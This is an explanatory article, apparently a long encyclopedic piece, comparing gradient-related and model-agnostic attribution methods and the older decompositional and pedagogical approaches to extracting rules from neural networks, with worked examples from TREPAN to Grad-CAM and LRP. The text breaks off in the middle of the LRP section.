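# Gradient-related and model-agnostic attribution: two families of methods for explaining a model's predictions

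## What attribution is, and what it means to have access to a model

Attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. When a network labels a photograph "dog", the parts are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the photograph. When a model estimates an insurance premium, the parts are entries in the applicant's credit record.

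Researchers have published dozens of these methods. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) divides them into "gradient-related methods and model agnostic methods". A gradient-related method sends a signal backward through the network, from the output to the input. This signal is often the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each part of the input changes slightly, but some methods in the group pass back another quantity. A model-agnostic method runs the model on chosen inputs and works from the outputs alone.

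Zhang and colleagues briefly compare this division, without arguing for the comparison, to an older one in rule extraction. Rule extraction turns a trained network into if-then rules. Decompositional methods derive the rules from the network's connections and weights, while pedagogical methods learn them from its outputs.

The division is common. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) separates model-agnostic attribution from attribution specific to deep networks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) sorts methods into two categories "based on their access requirements" and calls those that need only inputs and outputs "perturbation-based".

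### From a prediction to a list of scores

A model can be written as a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers x1, ..., xn, and returns one number, the prediction score f(x). Each xi is a feature, such as the brightness of one pixel. A network that sorts images into a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, so the explainer (the person or program producing the explanation) first picks a class and treats the output for that class as f.

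The network computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, and then rescales these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. An attribution method can explain either the logit or the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the logit when they searched for the image that best represents a class, because an image can gain probability for one class merely by lowering the scores of the others. An explanation of the probability can therefore be partly about the other classes.

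*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) contains the formal definition of attribution that many later papers build on. An attribution is a list of n numbers a1, ..., an, where ai is the contribution of feature xi to the prediction at x, relative to a reference input, or baseline, r. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. A network needs a full input, so a neutral input has to represent the absence of the cause. For object recognition, they suggest a black image.

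Different tasks need different references. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise choosing a reference by deciding what to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they used an all-zero image because the background is zero. For DNA sequences, they used either the expected background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the original sequence. None of these references is correct in an absolute sense, and a different choice can change the scores.

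With a reference in place, it makes sense to require that the scores account for the whole change in the output:

a1 + a2 + ... + an = f(x) − f(r)

An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. Completeness matters most when somebody uses the output as a quantity. If the model sets a premium 300 dollars above the reference, for example, complete scores add up to exactly 300 dollars.

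Completeness doesn't determine the individual scores. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that there are n unknown scores and only one prediction, so infinitely many lists of scores fit. They add that "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition to narrow the choice. Researchers therefore propose further properties that a good method should have, and much of the disagreement between methods stems from these properties.

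### Why a linear model needs no special method

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the results, plus a constant: f(x) = w1·x1 + ... + wn·xn + b. If feature xi changes by some amount, the output changes by wi times that amount. The coefficients form the gradient, which is the same at every input. Anyone who can read the coefficients can see how each feature affects the output.

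There are still two things to read off it, as an example from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, makes clear. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

Somebody deciding where to invest the next dollar should look at the coefficients, and the one for x2 is much larger. Now suppose the person has invested 100,000 dollars in x1 and 1,000 in x2. The predicted capital is 115,000 dollars, of which x1 contributes 105,000 and x2 contributes 10,000 (the paper misprints the last figure as 1,000). Most of the predicted capital therefore comes from x1, even though x2 has the larger coefficient.

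In a linear model, a feature's coefficient measures sensitivity, and the coefficient times the feature's distance from the reference measures contribution. Getting from one to the other takes a single multiplication, which leaves little room for error. Ancona and colleagues prove that all the methods they compare, which come from both families, give identical scores on a linear model.

An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model. A linear model's coefficients are a global explanation because they hold for every input. This kind of explanation doesn't work for an image network, where a given pixel may belong to a dog's ear in one photograph and to the sky in the next, so most attribution methods explain one prediction at a time. Zhang and colleagues treat the distinction as a scale, with explanations that cover a group of similar inputs in the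 middle.

(The words have a second use that can trip up a reader. Ancona and colleagues write "local attribution" for sensitivity to tiny changes and "global attribution" for contribution relative to a reference. Both of those can concern a single prediction. "Sensitivity" and "contribution" avoid the clash.)

### What changes when the model is not linear

A deep network is not linear, so its gradient differs from input to input. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the network near a given image with a linear function whose coefficients are the gradient at that image. They took the size of each coefficient as the importance of the corresponding pixel. The approximation is good only near the image, and a reference such as a black image is usually far away.

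A function with two features is enough to show the trouble. Let f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 as long as the sum is below 1, and let f stay at 1 once the sum reaches 1. Zhang and colleagues use this function to show how gradients can mislead, and Shrikumar and colleagues draw it as a small network. Take the input (1, 0.5) and the reference (0, 0). The relevant outputs are:

- f(0, 0) = 0
- f(1, 0) = 1
- f(0, 0.5) = 0.5
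- f(1, 0.5) = 1

Both features matter to this function. Below the ceiling, raising either by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. They are not equally important at this input, because x1 alone reaches the ceiling while x2 alone gets only halfway there.

The gradient at (1, 0.5) comes from a backward pass, one sweep from the network's output to its input. The network has two steps. It first computes h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), and then f = 1 − h. Running it forward at (1, 0.5), the quantity 1 − x1 − x2 is −0.5, so h is 0 and f is 1. The backward pass starts at the output and works out a rate for each step:

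1. If h rises slightly, f falls by the same amount. The rate is −1.
2. If x1 or x2 changes slightly, 1 − x1 − x2 stays negative and h stays at 0. The rate is 0.
3. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the rates along the way: −1 × 0 = 0 for each feature.

So the gradient is (0, 0). The output rises from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, but using the gradient as scores attributes none of this increase to either feature. These scores also violate completeness, because they add up to 0 instead of 1. Completeness rules out (0, 0) but allows every pair of the form (a, 1 − a), so it doesn't determine how much of the increase to attribute to x1.

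The gradient of (0, 0) correctly measures sensitivity at (1, 0.5), where a small change to either feature doesn't change the prediction, but it is a poor measure of contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the zero a flaw in using the gradient for attribution, because they hold that if an input and its reference differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature should have a nonzero score.

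Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, find both notions of importance reasonable and prove that one list of scores cannot in general satisfy both. Their proof concerns functions made of linear pieces, like the one above. For sensitivity, they require the scores to stay the same for all inputs within one piece, and for contribution, they require a version of completeness in which the output can be recovered from the scores and the input. A linear piece with n features has n coefficients and a constant, so a list of n scores is one number short. On the flat part of the ceiling function, the coefficients are 0 and 0 and the constant is 1, so the entire output comes from the constant, which the gradient leaves out.

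### What the explainer can reach

Computing that backward pass required access to the value of h inside the network and the rule that produces it. Someone who could only submit pairs of numbers and read the result would have to use outputs like the four listed above. Each run of the network on an input the explainer chooses is called a query.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines levels of access for outside inspectors of AI systems. Black-box access means designing inputs, querying the system and analysing the outputs. White-box access means full access to the system, including its weights, its activations (the values inside the network during a run, like h) and its gradients. Grey-box access is anything in between. One variety, "de facto white-box" access, lets inspectors run whatever they like on the system without being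 able to copy its parameters. That is enough for a gradient-related method, which needs the result of a backward pass but not a copy of the weights.

Anyone with white-box access to a model can also send it queries, so everyone who can use the model can apply model-agnostic methods, but only some of them can apply gradient-related ones. This difference matters for audits. Casper and colleagues reported in early 2024 that, as far as was publicly known, voluntary outside audits of the most advanced systems had mostly relied on black-box access.

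Papers also differ on what counts as an output. Casper and colleagues place the probabilities from which a model samples its answers under grey-box access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also treats access to log-probabilities as more than black-box access. Papers on attribution tend to treat a class probability as an ordinary output. The difference matters to anyone who studies a model by querying it, because a probability shows much smaller changes than a label, which stays the same until the prediction flips.

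The line between the families is also less sharp than the labels suggest, because an explainer with only black-box access can approximate a gradient by querying the model. It runs the model once at x, then once more for each feature with that feature raised by a small step, and divides each change in the output by the step. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains why this is rarely attractive. The number of runs grows with the number of features, so a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,001 of them. The step size is also hard to choose, because a large step gives a poor approximation and a very small one leads to large rounding errors. A backward pass computes all 10,000 rates at once, to machine precision, and takes only a small constant multiple of the computation needed for one run.

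Researchers disagree about how much this division matters. Zhang and colleagues separate the methods by access, which would make the choice of family depend on what access the explainer has to the model. Others hold that the two families compute the same thing in different ways. Ancona and colleagues provide some evidence for this by showing that the change in output from setting one feature to zero, which can be measured with queries alone, equals the feature's value times an average of the gradient with respect to that feature. Still others would sort methods by what they measure. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, organise the field around choices such as the reference input and what it means for a feature to be absent. On their account, scores from either family have meaning only relative to those choices.

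## The older division in rule extraction: reading the weights or querying the network

In the 1990s, when explanations were lists of if-then rules, researchers were already sorting explanation methods by whether they read a network's weights or only queried it. Many artificial intelligence programs of the time were expert systems, which reasoned from handwritten rules. An expert system could justify a conclusion by listing the rules behind it, but a neural network contains only weights. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, dates the field to the late 1980s, when Stephen Gallant built expert systems that used a network instead of a rule base and needed a routine to explain their inferences.

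Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, argued that people might never realise the full potential of trained networks without some explanation. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, restates their reasons for extracting rules, mainly to give users that explanation. Rules would also let engineers inspect networks in safety-critical work such as air traffic control, let an experienced user predict where a network would fail on new cases, and help scientists find relationships in their data. For software verification, extracted rules don't prove that a network meets its specification, but they give engineers something to compare with the specification, which Diederich considers about half of the job.

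Rule extraction is usually global, unlike most attribution. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) counts 81 distinct methods, of which only 3 are local.

### The 1995 classification

Andrews and colleagues compared methods on five dimensions: the form of the rules, their quality, the amount of computation required, whether the method needs a special kind of network or training, and "translucency", which is how much the method uses the network's internal structure.

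Rule extraction methods fall into three classes of translucency. Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit separately and then combine them, while pedagogical methods look for rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs. Eclectic methods have elements of both. Duch's *Understanding the data* outlines one eclectic method, DEDEC, which ranks the inputs by analysing the weights and then applies an ordinary rule learner to selected cases, using only the important inputs.

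El Mekkaoui and colleagues compare translucency to today's distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic methods, much as Zhang and colleagues do. Their review also includes the causal index, a score from the 1990s that multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. In a network of linear units, this total is the gradient. They class the causal index, an early method related to gradient-related attribution, as eclectic rather than decompositional. It is debatable whether the later gradient-related methods are decompositional.

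Andrews and colleagues also set out four measures of rule quality:

- Accuracy is the share of new examples that the rules classify correctly.
- Fidelity is the share of examples on which the rules and the network agree.
- Consistency means that rules from different training runs classify new examples in the same way.
- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

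Zhou showed that accuracy and fidelity can conflict. If the network misclassifies an example, the rules can match either the network or the truth, but not both. Zhou therefore recommended ignoring fidelity when the goal is an accurate and readable classifier, and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. Rules that are more accurate than the network are a bad sign when trying to understand it, because they don't describe how it behaves.

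### Reading the weights

A single unit is enough to show how decompositional methods work. Suppose it has three inputs, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true), with weights 4, 3 and −6 and a bias of −2. The bias is a constant that the unit adds to the weighted inputs:

s = 4·x1 + 3·x2 − 6·x3 − 2

The unit fires, meaning that it outputs 1, if s is above 0. Otherwise it outputs 0.

A rule for when the unit fires can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. With n inputs there are therefore 3^n possible combinations of conditions, or 27 for this unit. The KT algorithm, which Fu (1991) introduced in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* and tested on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors, uses the weights to shorten the search. Following the description by Zhang and colleagues, it works like this on the example:

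1. Sort the inputs by the sign of their weights. Here x1 and x2 are positive and x3 is negative.
2. Find combinations of positive inputs that make the unit fire when the negative inputs are 0. Input x1 is enough by itself, because 4 − 2 = 2, and so is x2, because 3 − 2 = 1.
3. For each combination, find the negative inputs that have to be false. If x3 is true, the sum for x1 falls to 4 − 6 − 2 = −4 and the sum for x2 falls to −5, so both rules need x3 to be false.

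The result is two rules: the unit fires if x1 is true and x3 is false, and it fires if x2 is true and x3 is false. If x3 is true, the unit doesn't fire even when x1 and x2 are both true, because 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1.

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains why the signs of the weights help. Raising an input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards firing, so no rule for firing needs that input to be false. Each input then has two options instead of three, which cuts the number of combinations from 3^n to 2^n, or from about 3.5 billion to about one million for 20 inputs.

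The number of combinations still doubles with every extra input, so Fu's algorithm also limits the number of conditions in a rule. With 20 inputs and at most three conditions, only 1,351 combinations remain, but the search misses any rule that needs more than three. The sizes of the weights allow a further shortcut. If the input with the largest weight can't make the unit fire by itself, no other single input can. Craven notes that the search can take exponential time even with this shortcut.

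In a network with hidden layers, the algorithm finds rules for every unit, then substitutes each hidden unit's rules wherever that unit appears in another rule. Suppose an output fires if either of two hidden units fires. The first hidden unit fires if x1 and x2 are true, and the second fires if x5 is true. After substitution, the output's rule becomes "x1 and x2, or x5". This works only if hidden units are close to fully on or fully off. Craven objects that the hidden units of trained networks often take intermediate values. He adds that a single unit often has no clear meaning because the network spreads each concept over many units.

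In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik looked for a more compact kind of rule, of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". One rule requiring two of three conditions replaces three ordinary rules. They worked with networks that start from rules written by human experts and then learn from data. Their M-of-N method groups similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average, removes groups that don't affect the output, and adjusts the biases. It then writes one rule for each unit.

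For the example unit, the method would group the weights 4 and 3 and replace both with 3.5. The unit would still fire exactly when at least one of x1 and x2 is true and x3 is false. If the weights had been 4 and 1, averaging would have changed the function. Before averaging, x2 alone would give 1 − 2 = −1, so the unit would not fire, while x1 alone would make it fire. After averaging, both inputs would have the same weight, and no choice of bias could preserve that difference. The method therefore depends on weights that already form tight groups. Craven points out that this is a fair assumption for Towell and Shavlik's networks, whose weights begin in groups because they come from rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method reduces the computation required from exponential to roughly cubic in the problem's size.

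### Querying the network

Someone who can't see the weights can still find the same rule by running the unit on all eight inputs:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unit fires on exactly the three inputs where x3 is false and at least one of x1 and x2 is true, so the rule is again "x1 or x2, and not x3". The table doesn't determine the weights, because many units produce the same outputs, including one with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a bias of −0.5. The difference between these units doesn't matter for a rule about the unit's outputs.

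A full table is infeasible for large networks, so a pedagogical method has to choose its queries and generalise from the answers. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) proposed treating rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search. They presented their best-known algorithm, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996). TREPAN learns a decision tree, in which each path is a series of tests on the input that ends in a class and amounts to an if-then rule.

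An ordinary tree learner has a fixed set of examples, and each test divides them into smaller groups, so at the lower levels there may be only a handful left for choosing the next test. TREPAN avoids this by using the network as an "oracle" to label as many new examples as it needs. To choose a test at some point in the tree, it generates random inputs that would reach that point and runs the network on them. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data. Craven and Shavlik had the algorithm consider at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test.

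TREPAN also decides which part of the tree to extend next. For each unfinished node n, it calculates:

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that reach the node, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. If 40% of inputs reach a node and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them, the node scores 0.04. A node with 10% reach and 50% agreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first.

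TREPAN's tests have an m-of-n form, like Towell and Shavlik's rules. To build each test, TREPAN starts with the best test on a single feature. It then tries adding conditions one at a time, either keeping the required number m the same or raising it by one, and keeps changes that separate the classes better. TREPAN stops growing a branch when further queries show that it is very likely that nearly all inputs there belong to one class. Craven and Shavlik set both tolerances in this stopping rule to 5%. They also limited the tree to 15 tests (internal nodes) to keep it readable.

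They tried TREPAN on four data sets: heart disease diagnoses, promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene), protein-coding regions of DNA, and votes in the US Congress. For comparison, they trained C4.5, a standard tree learner, directly on the data.

| Data set | Features | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Average tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
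| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Voting | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also far smaller on protein coding, where C4.5's trees averaged 155 tests. On the other data sets, the gain in readability is less clear, because each of TREPAN's m-of-n tests can contain several conditions. On promoters, TREPAN's trees contained about 24 conditions and C4.5's about 11.

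The fidelity figures are good for such small trees, but on promoters the tree and the network still disagreed on one test example in seven. The networks were also small, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. Fidelity measures only whether the outputs agree, so a tree with perfect fidelity might still reach its answers by quite different steps from the network's.

Craven and Shavlik's main claim is that TREPAN is general. It doesn't depend on how the network is built or trained, and they argue that it could extract trees from other opaque models, such as classifiers that compare each new case with stored examples. Craven later applied it to groups of networks working together, to a network that predicts exchange rates, and to one that controls elevators.

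### More inputs and more layers

The two approaches have different weaknesses. The number of layers is a serious problem for decompositional methods, because replacing hidden units with their rules multiplies the rules. Suppose every unit has two rules with two conditions each. A network with one layer of such units has 2 rules per output. With two layers, each condition stands for a hidden unit with two rules of its own, so each output has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Three layers give 128 and four give 32,768, before any simplification. Craven observed that rule sets tend to grow with the network even when the larger network computes nothing more complicated.

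A pedagogical method never has to combine rules across layers, so an extra layer only makes each query slower. Extra inputs are a bigger problem, because the same number of queries then covers a smaller share of the possible input combinations. For the example unit, the rule "if x1 and not x3, it fires" leaves x2 free. Checking this rule from the weights takes one sum. The lowest possible value of s is 4 − 2 = 2, so the unit always fires when the rule's conditions hold. Checking it by queries alone, with no other knowledge of the function, takes two runs, one for each value of x2. If the rule left 30 inputs free, the weights would still require only one sum, but checking every case by queries would take about a billion runs.

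Diederich ran into a practical version of the problem when he extracted rules from text classifiers. The classifiers were support vector machines, another kind of opaque model, trained on 914 business news articles. Their features were word frequencies. The tree learner that produced the rules couldn't handle them all efficiently, so he gave it only the first 200. For a classifier that identified an article's author, it produced seven rules using nine words. One rule attributes an article to the author if "percent" is frequent enough, "product" is rare enough and "interest" is absent. The tree made few errors on its training data, but Diederich doubts that people can make much sense of rules built from isolated words.

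Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, used the weights without giving each hidden unit its own rule. His method, validity interval analysis, gives every unit a range of possible values and uses the weights to narrow the ranges, working both forward and backward through the network. To test a rule, Thrun assumes that its conditions hold but the network gives a different answer. If the ranges contradict each other, no such input exists, which proves the rule. In the example, s is between 2 and 5 when x1 is true and x3 is false. An output of 0 requires s to be 0 or less, so the output cannot be 0.

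Thrun tested the method on a network that models a robot arm with five joints, looking for rules about which positions keep the arm from hitting the table. Some rules were general, including one that limited only two joint angles and covered 17.1% of all positions. But the first 100 rules together covered only 47.8% of positions, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4%, because positions near the boundary between safe and unsafe needed very specific rules. The method can also fail to confirm a correct rule, since it analyses each layer of weights separately and its ranges come out too wide. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

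Later reviewers disagree about where Thrun's method belongs. Zhou calls it pedagogical because its rules lead directly from inputs to outputs, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues call it eclectic because it uses the weights. Translucency combines two criteria that usually go together but don't have to: what a method needs access to, and whether its explanation describes the individual units or only the network's outputs.

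Theoretical results show that neither approach can guarantee short rules in a reasonable time. Any function of true-or-false inputs can be written as a list of "and" rules joined by "or". According to Diederich's summary, Mostefa Golea showed in 1996 that finding the shortest such list for a trained network with hidden layers is hard in the worst case. This result does not apply to single-layer networks, but finding the best M-of-N rule for one is also hard. Golea also showed that Craven and Shavlik's query-based algorithm of 1994 can take more than polynomial time. Zhou reports that extracting rules from a network and learning them directly from data are both NP-hard in many cases, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

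These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, including Golea, still counted a consistent theoretical basis among the field's main needs in *Truth will come to light* (1998). They also extended the 1995 classification to other kinds of network, such as recurrent networks, which process sequences. Zhou credits them with a fourth class, "compositional", mainly for methods that turn a recurrent network into a finite-state machine, a diagram of states and the steps between them.

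### Extractors for deep networks

Interest in rule extraction fell after the 1990s and returned with deep learning. The newer decompositional methods mostly avoid reading weights. Several of them build on CRED, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to each hidden and output unit to predict the unit's value from the values that enter it. In effect, CRED applies the pedagogical approach to one unit at a time. It still needs the network's internal activations, but not its weights.

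As El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe, DeepRED extended CRED to networks with several hidden layers and removed unimportant inputs. REM-D used a newer tree learner and merged the rules along the way. The running time of both can grow exponentially with the network's depth and the size of the training set, and a later method, ECLAIRE, was designed to overcome this. Some methods make extraction easier by penalising complexity during training or removing the network's less important units. This leaves less to translate into rules, but the rules then describe the simplified network.

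Researchers have also continued to develop query-based methods. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks* (2022) extracts Horn rules, a restricted type of if-then rule from which a computer can draw conclusions in polynomial time. On records of liver cancer patients, its method was twice as fast as one that learns decision trees. However, the extracted rules may not hold for untested inputs. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) studies how hard it is to verify such rules.

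*From MLPs to Logic*, by Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (July 2026), still uses the three classes from 1995. It describes decompositional methods as highly faithful but computationally demanding, and pedagogical ones as easier to scale and independent of the network's design. The paper's own system is pedagogical. It fits a decision tree to a network's predictions, turns the tree into rules, and removes rules that contribute little. For breast cancer diagnosis, it produced four rules that were 92% accurate, compared with 94% for the network. For diabetes, it produced eight rules that were 73% accurate, compared with 77% for the network.

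Part of the pruning involved removing rules and checking how accuracy changed. On the breast cancer data, dropping three of the 14 rules raised accuracy from 89% to 92%. By Zhou's distinction, this made the rules a better classifier but not necessarily a better explanation of the network, because a rule that lowers accuracy may correctly reproduce the network's mistakes.

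## Gradient-related methods and the case for using the network's internals

The decompositional methods of the 1990s translated each unit of a network into rules, and the number of rules multiplied with every layer. Gradient-related attribution also uses the network's weights, but instead of deriving rules, it passes numbers from the output back to the input, multiplying and adding them at each layer. The computation therefore grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The result is less informative than a set of rules because it is only one score per feature for one prediction.

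### The case for a backward pass

Supporters of gradient-related methods usually cite speed first. Simonyan and colleagues scored every pixel of an image with a single backward pass. A method that alters the input has to run the network again for each alteration, and according to Ancona and colleagues, these runs can take hours for one image.

Altered inputs also make a method's results harder to interpret. To measure what a pixel contributes, a query-based method has to replace it with something else, and the new picture may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may then drop simply because the picture is unnatural. The plain gradient avoids this problem because the network only processes the original image, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient-related methods described below, also run the network on artificial inputs.

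The signal also passes through the network's trained weights, so the scores draw on the computation that produced the prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to divide a prediction among the input features by passing back the contributions of all the neurons in between. Wang and colleagues add that a trained network needs no changes, because a backward pass already yields its gradients.

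Some early experiments support the claim that the scores are useful. Simonyan and colleagues used gradient heatmaps to locate objects in photographs, although their network had been trained only on labels, without the objects' positions. In a 2013 competition, their method failed on 46.4% of test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their own 2012 entry, both of which had been trained on marked positions. The heatmap was only partly responsible for this result. It often covered only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used a segmentation algorithm to extend the highlighted area to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

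Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find a design flaw in a chemistry network. Several atoms in a molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms, because the network didn't fully combine its information about atoms with its information about pairs of atoms. This shows that attribution can help with debugging, but not that debugging requires a backward pass. The atoms contributed identically to the output, so querying the network could have revealed the same pattern.

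### The plain gradient

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient as an explanation before deep networks became common. For a classifier that gives the probability p(x) of one of two classes, the score of feature xi is:

ai = ∂p/∂xi

The derivative ∂p/∂xi is the rate at which p changes when xi alone changes slightly. A positive score means that raising the feature makes the class more likely, and the size of the score measures how strong the effect is. Baehrens and colleagues applied the gradient to drug discovery, where chemists modify a promising compound to improve its properties. The gradient suits this task because the chemists want to know which changes would alter the prediction.

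Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks. A colour pixel has red, green and blue values, so they scored each pixel by the largest of its three gradients, ignoring signs. Without signs, the heatmap does not show whether a pixel supports the prediction or counts against it.

Baehrens and colleagues already noticed that the gradient is zero wherever the probability is constant. This didn't concern them much, because their main type of classifier rarely produces completely flat probabilities. Deep networks, however, often have flat regions, as does the ceiling function (x1 + x2, capped at 1), which has a gradient of (0, 0) at (1, 0.5). Researchers call this saturation. The features have already had their full effect, so small changes to them no longer change the output. Saturation and noise are the two main problems that later methods try to solve.

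### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Most of the networks in this literature use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The hidden unit h in the ceiling network is a ReLU. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced the deconvolutional network, which passes an activation back towards the image to show which patterns in the image activate a given part of a network. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this backward pass is the same as computing a gradient, except at the ReLUs.

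Let R be the signal that reaches a ReLU from the output side during the backward pass. The methods differ in when they let it through:

- The gradient passes R back if z was positive during the forward run.
- Deconvolution passes R back if R itself is positive, whatever z was.
- Guided backpropagation, which Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, passes R back only if both are positive.

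| Forward input z | Backward signal R | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discarding negative signals can make heatmaps cleaner, but it also loses information. For example, the ceiling function at (0.2, 0.3) is well below its ceiling, so raising either feature raises the output. The network computes h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) = 0.5 and then f = 1 − h = 0.5. The signal that reaches h is −1, because a higher h means a lower output. The gradient multiplies this signal by each feature's weight, also −1, which gives the correct rates of (1, 1). Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard the −1 and give (0, 0), so they miss the effect of both features, which raise the output by lowering h.

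Neither rule helps with saturation. At (1, 0.5), both still give (0, 0), as Shrikumar and colleagues point out for saturated inputs in general.

A later method, RectGrad, passes R back only if z times R exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues explain that irrelevant features can still produce small positive values at the ReLUs, and the threshold is meant to remove these because they may cause noise. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation produces similar heatmaps even after random values replace the trained weights. This is one reason guided backpropagation and deconvolution are now mainly of historical interest.

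### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. The method is designed for convolutional networks, which apply many small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns are often complex and the grid is much coarser than the image.

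Let A1, ..., AK be the feature maps of that layer. Grad-CAM calculates a weight for each map and then adds the maps together:

wk = the average of ∂f/∂Ak over all positions in the map

heatmap = max(0, w1·A1 + ... + wK·AK)

The maximum removes negative values, so the heatmap shows only the regions that support the class. The method then enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image. An earlier method, CAM, could calculate the weights only for networks with a particular pooling layer. Using gradients removed this restriction.

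Grad-CAM gives smooth heatmaps of regions, but its scores don't add up to the prediction. Multiplying these scores by those from guided backpropagation gives a sharper heatmap, called Guided Grad-CAM. Shrikumar and colleagues object that this method again discards negative signals.

Averaging the gradients can also hide an effect. Suppose a feature map has only two positions, with activations of 4 and 2 and gradients of 1 and −1. The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives the map a weight of 0. HiResCAM, a newer variant, instead multiplies each activation by its own gradient. This gives 4 and −2, which preserves each position's contribution.

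### Gradient times input and LRP

The methods so far mostly measure sensitivity. The simplest way to estimate contribution is to treat the network as if it were linear and multiply each rate by the feature's value:

ai = xi · ∂f/∂xi

Researchers first proposed this method, gradient times input, to make heatmaps sharper. Ancona and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the original image. They think a better reason to multiply by the input is that it turns a rate into a contribution relative to a reference of zero. In the ceiling example, the scores are (1 × 0, 0.5 × 0) = (0, 0), so saturation remains a problem.

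Gradient times input can also change abruptly. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU that outputs x − 10 when x is above 10 and 0 otherwise. At x = 9.99, the gradient is 0 and so is the score. At x = 10.01, the gradient is 1 and the score is 10.01, although the output has risen by only 0.01. The score and the output differ because of the bias of −10, which the score leaves out because attributions are assigned only to features.

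Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes back shares of the prediction instead of rates. It begins by giving the output unit a "relevance" equal to the prediction f(x). Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. Let zij be the value of unit i times its weight into unit j, and let zj be the total input to unit j, including its bias. Under the most common rule, the relevance of unit i is:

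Ri = the sum, over all units j that i feeds into, of Rj · zij / (zj ± ε)

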